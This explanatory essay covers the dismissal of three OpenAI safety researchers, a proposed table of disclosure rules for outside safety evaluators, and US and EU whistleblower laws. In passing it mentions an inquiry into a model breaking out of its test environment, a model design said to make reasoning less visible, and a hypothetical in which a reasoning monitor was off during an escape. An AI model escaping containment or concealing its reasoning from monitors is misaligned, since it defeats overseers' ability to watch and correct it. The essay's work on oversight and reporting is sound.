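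Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. They say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time. Balesni discussed his work between companies with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

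Korbak later wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He called this a pretext and said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

Wang's case concerns an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't. The inbox's messages appeared alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

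Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises further reporting by the Wall Street Journal on the investigation. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny leaking to the press and argue that the article undermined their efforts to limit such designs.

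### What nobody disputes and what nobody outside knows

Neither side has publicly disputed that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, that Balesni shared edited material, or that Wang still had access to the executive's inbox. They disagree about the rules. OpenAI refers to clear policies and established procedures, whereas the researchers describe policies still under development. A dated copy of the rules would help show who is right, but only alongside the messages and documents at issue.

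OpenAI has not named the information or the specific rules. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. A company can have good reasons to say little, since describing a mishandled secret may reveal it, and employers usually keep personnel matters private. But the remaining staff then can't tell which conduct to avoid. Disappearing messages don't settle whether someone leaked, because people use them for ordinary privacy and a deleted message can't prove a leak or clear anyone.

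On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three employees it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they wanted Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

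The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it named METR one of its four embedded partners. OpenAI had also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which include stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

In April 2024, OpenAI had a similar dispute over whether a researcher's exchange with outsiders was allowed. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its team on controlling future superintelligent systems, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what information the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In the 2026 case, however,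 OpenAI had itself brought in one of the outside organisations and assigned an employee to talk to it.

### Rules for ordinary conversations

If the rules are vague, honest people will eventually break them. Suppose an inquiry lasts six weeks and a researcher has ten conversations a week with outsiders. If each conversation has a 1 percent chance of including something the company later considers confidential, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45 percent. The 1 percent is an assumption, but if the chance is above zero, people whose jobs involve talking to outsiders will run the highest risk.

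A company can reduce the guesswork with a written list that matches each kind of material to the people who may receive it:

| Material | Evaluators assigned to the inquiry | Other outside safety researchers | Safety staff at a rival company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research ideas without internal results | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| The fact that a safeguard failed, with dates and affected runs | Yes | Ask | Ask |
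| Transcripts and monitoring records | Yes, on company machines | No | No |
| Model designs and training methods | Ask | No | No |
| Copies of weights | No | No | No |

These entries are suggestions that a company would adjust for each inquiry. The company should list people as well as organisations. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in, but an employee who knows only this can't tell whether everyone at Redwood may discuss those records. The column for rivals matters because agreements between companies, such as those Balesni worked on, are impossible if their safety staff can't talk to one another.

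When researchers have to ask before sharing something, they need a named person to ask who understands the research and has authority to decide. That person has to answer within one working day, because researchers will start deciding for themselves if they wait a week. A deputy should cover absences. If neither replies, the question should go to a senior executive, and silence should never count as permission. If 60 researchers each ask one question a week and each answer takes 15 minutes, the work takes 15 hours a week, less than half of one person's time.

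The company should also record each disclosure, with the date, the recipient, the version of any document and the permission that covered it. For routine material, one line in a shared log is enough. A researcher accused of leaking can then show that someone approved the exchange, and an investigator can check it without asking for a personal phone. This works only if official conversations take place in a channel that keeps messages. Employees may prefer disappearing messages because they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, so the company should offer a secure archive rather than simply forbid such messages.

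All of this needs to be in place before an incident, when nobody has a particular conversation to defend or punish. An unprecedented inquiry will still raise questions that the list doesn't answer, so on the first day of the inquiry the company can add a page naming the evaluators, the employees who may speak to them and the channel they will use. Each version of the rules should carry a date and apply only to later conduct, so that nobody loses a job over something the company allowed at the time.

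If nearly every entry on a list is "Ask", the list has failed, because it only moves the guesswork to one overworked person. An empty log during an active inquiry probably means that people are talking without recording it, or that they are too worried to talk at all.

### A monitoring failure during an inquiry

Suppose outside evaluators are investigating how a model escaped its test environment. On Tuesday afternoon, a researcher who isn't part of the inquiry discovers that the program that monitors models' reasoning was off for 40 hours the month before. The gap overlaps with the escape. The monitor failed because of a new model design, which the company considers one of its most valuable secrets. The researcher can handle this in five steps:

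1. **Reporting inside.** The researcher immediately tells the security engineer on duty and the person leading the company's side of the inquiry, because the monitor may still be failing. The original logs stay where they are, and the researcher asks for a hold on any automatic deletion.
2. **Separating the fact from the cause.** One note gives the times of the gap and the 300 runs it affected. Another explains how the design caused it.
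3. **Checking the list.** The note about the gap may go to the assigned evaluators without further permission. The company's contact for the inquiry sends it that afternoon and logs it. The note about the design needs a decision.
4. **Getting an answer.** By Wednesday afternoon, the named person lets two evaluators read the explanation on a company machine. They may report that a design change disabled the monitor, but not describe the design.
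5. **Declining other requests.** On Wednesday evening, a friend at another safety organisation asks on Signal whether the rumours about a monitor are true. The friend isn't assigned to the inquiry, so the researcher doesn't discuss it, even to say that the rumours are wrong.

The evaluators learn about the gap within hours, and the design stays secret. Without a list, the researcher would have had to either tell the evaluators too much or let them investigate while misunderstanding the monitoring.

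The case is harder if a manager wants to withhold the note about the gap until a new model has gone on sale. The list already permits that disclosure, so the manager shouldn't be able to block it alone. If the person leading the inquiry also refuses, the researcher can go to the board's safety committee or use an anonymous internal channel.

Such a refusal is plausible. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

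### Where the law limits secrecy

Some disclosures don't need the company's permission. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", for better whistleblower protection (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). That summer, senators asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman about agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had reportedly complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

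Several measures now protect or would protect people who report problems at AI companies:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Who may receive the information | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI rules |
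| EU Whistleblower Directive, with AI Act breaches included from August 2026 | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff | Internal channels, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Breaches of the EU rules it lists, including the AI Act |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
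| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |

SB 53 would probably cover safety researchers in jobs like those of the three, but not a contractor or an engineer from another department who came across the same danger. It also doesn't list outside evaluators, journalists or rivals among the protected recipients, so it doesn't protect an employee for telling METR about a real danger, even if the company's rules permit the conversation. The law would apply if a company fired a covered employee for warning a manager about such a danger, which OpenAI denies doing.

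The threshold is also high. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a 40-hour monitoring gap may not qualify. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If the company in the example had promised continuous monitoring in its framework, the researcher could have reasonable cause to report a breach to the attorney general, whatever the manager said.

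Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform its officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

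The European rules protect more people. An evaluator working inside a company in the EU could be covered as a contractor or a contractor's employee. A covered person may also go public if they reported a breach through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but may struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

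The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret, but it doesn't protect their jobs. The 2025 bill would protect their jobs and prevent companies from using employment agreements to remove its protections. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024), had written to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. The bill also covers security lapses, so it would help an employee who discovers that half the company can copy the weights.

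### A channel for concerns can carry secrets too

Security staff have serious objections to researchers talking openly with outside safety groups. Nevo described how intelligence services recruit people by appealing to their existing beliefs, and "the public deserves to know what this model can do" is an effective appeal to a safety researcher. A recruiter could pose as an auditor. An employee caught selling secrets could also claim afterwards to have been a whistleblower. Even honest recipients keep what they learn on phones and laptops that the company can't protect.

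The risk of a leak rises with the number of people told, as it does with the number who have access to the weights. If 60 researchers each confide in five different outsiders who are each 99 percent reliable, the chance that none of the 300 leaks anything is about 5 percent. If the researchers instead report to an office of five equally reliable people, the chance of no leak is about 95 percent. This calculation treats all the information as equally sensitive, which it isn't, but it shows why a security officer would accept a reporting office more readily than a general freedom to talk.

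Protected routes address much of the objection because they limit who receives information and what they receive. The reporter can verify that an official channel is genuine. A report about a failed monitor needs dates and logs but seldom a description of the model's design. A regulator that needs more can ask for it under its own confidentiality rules. Someone who sends a training recipe to a rival can't plausibly claim that the law protected the disclosure. The receiving office also needs strong security, since a collection of reports on frontier companies' weaknesses would interest intelligence services.

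Employees will use these routes only if they expect someone to act. In 2024 Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how staff were using its new safety hotline and how the company followed up on reports, according to an article reposted by CapEdge. A company can answer such questions by regularly publishing how many reports it received, how long they took to resolve and how many led to a change. If the official route seems useless, a worried researcher is more likely to turn to a journalist or a friend instead.

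Anonymity also gives reporters less protection in a small team. If only three people knew that a monitor was off, a manager can guess who reported it. An outside lawyer or ombudsperson can receive the report, remove details that point to one person, and, unless the danger is urgent, wait until more people know about the problem before passing on the rest. Reports to a regulator should stay out of the company's disclosure log, since an entry would identify the reporter.

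Leak investigators who find a message to a regulator or the ombudsperson should stop reading and pass it to a lawyer outside the security team. They can still suspend someone's access immediately when they suspect a leak, because a suspension is reversible. Before any dismissal, someone outside the employee's reporting line should check whether the disclosure was permitted or protected. The employee should get a confidential written statement that identifies the material, the recipient and the rule allegedly broken, and have a few days to respond. If the statement would contain a secret, the employee can read it in the company's offices with a lawyer bound by the same confidentiality rules.
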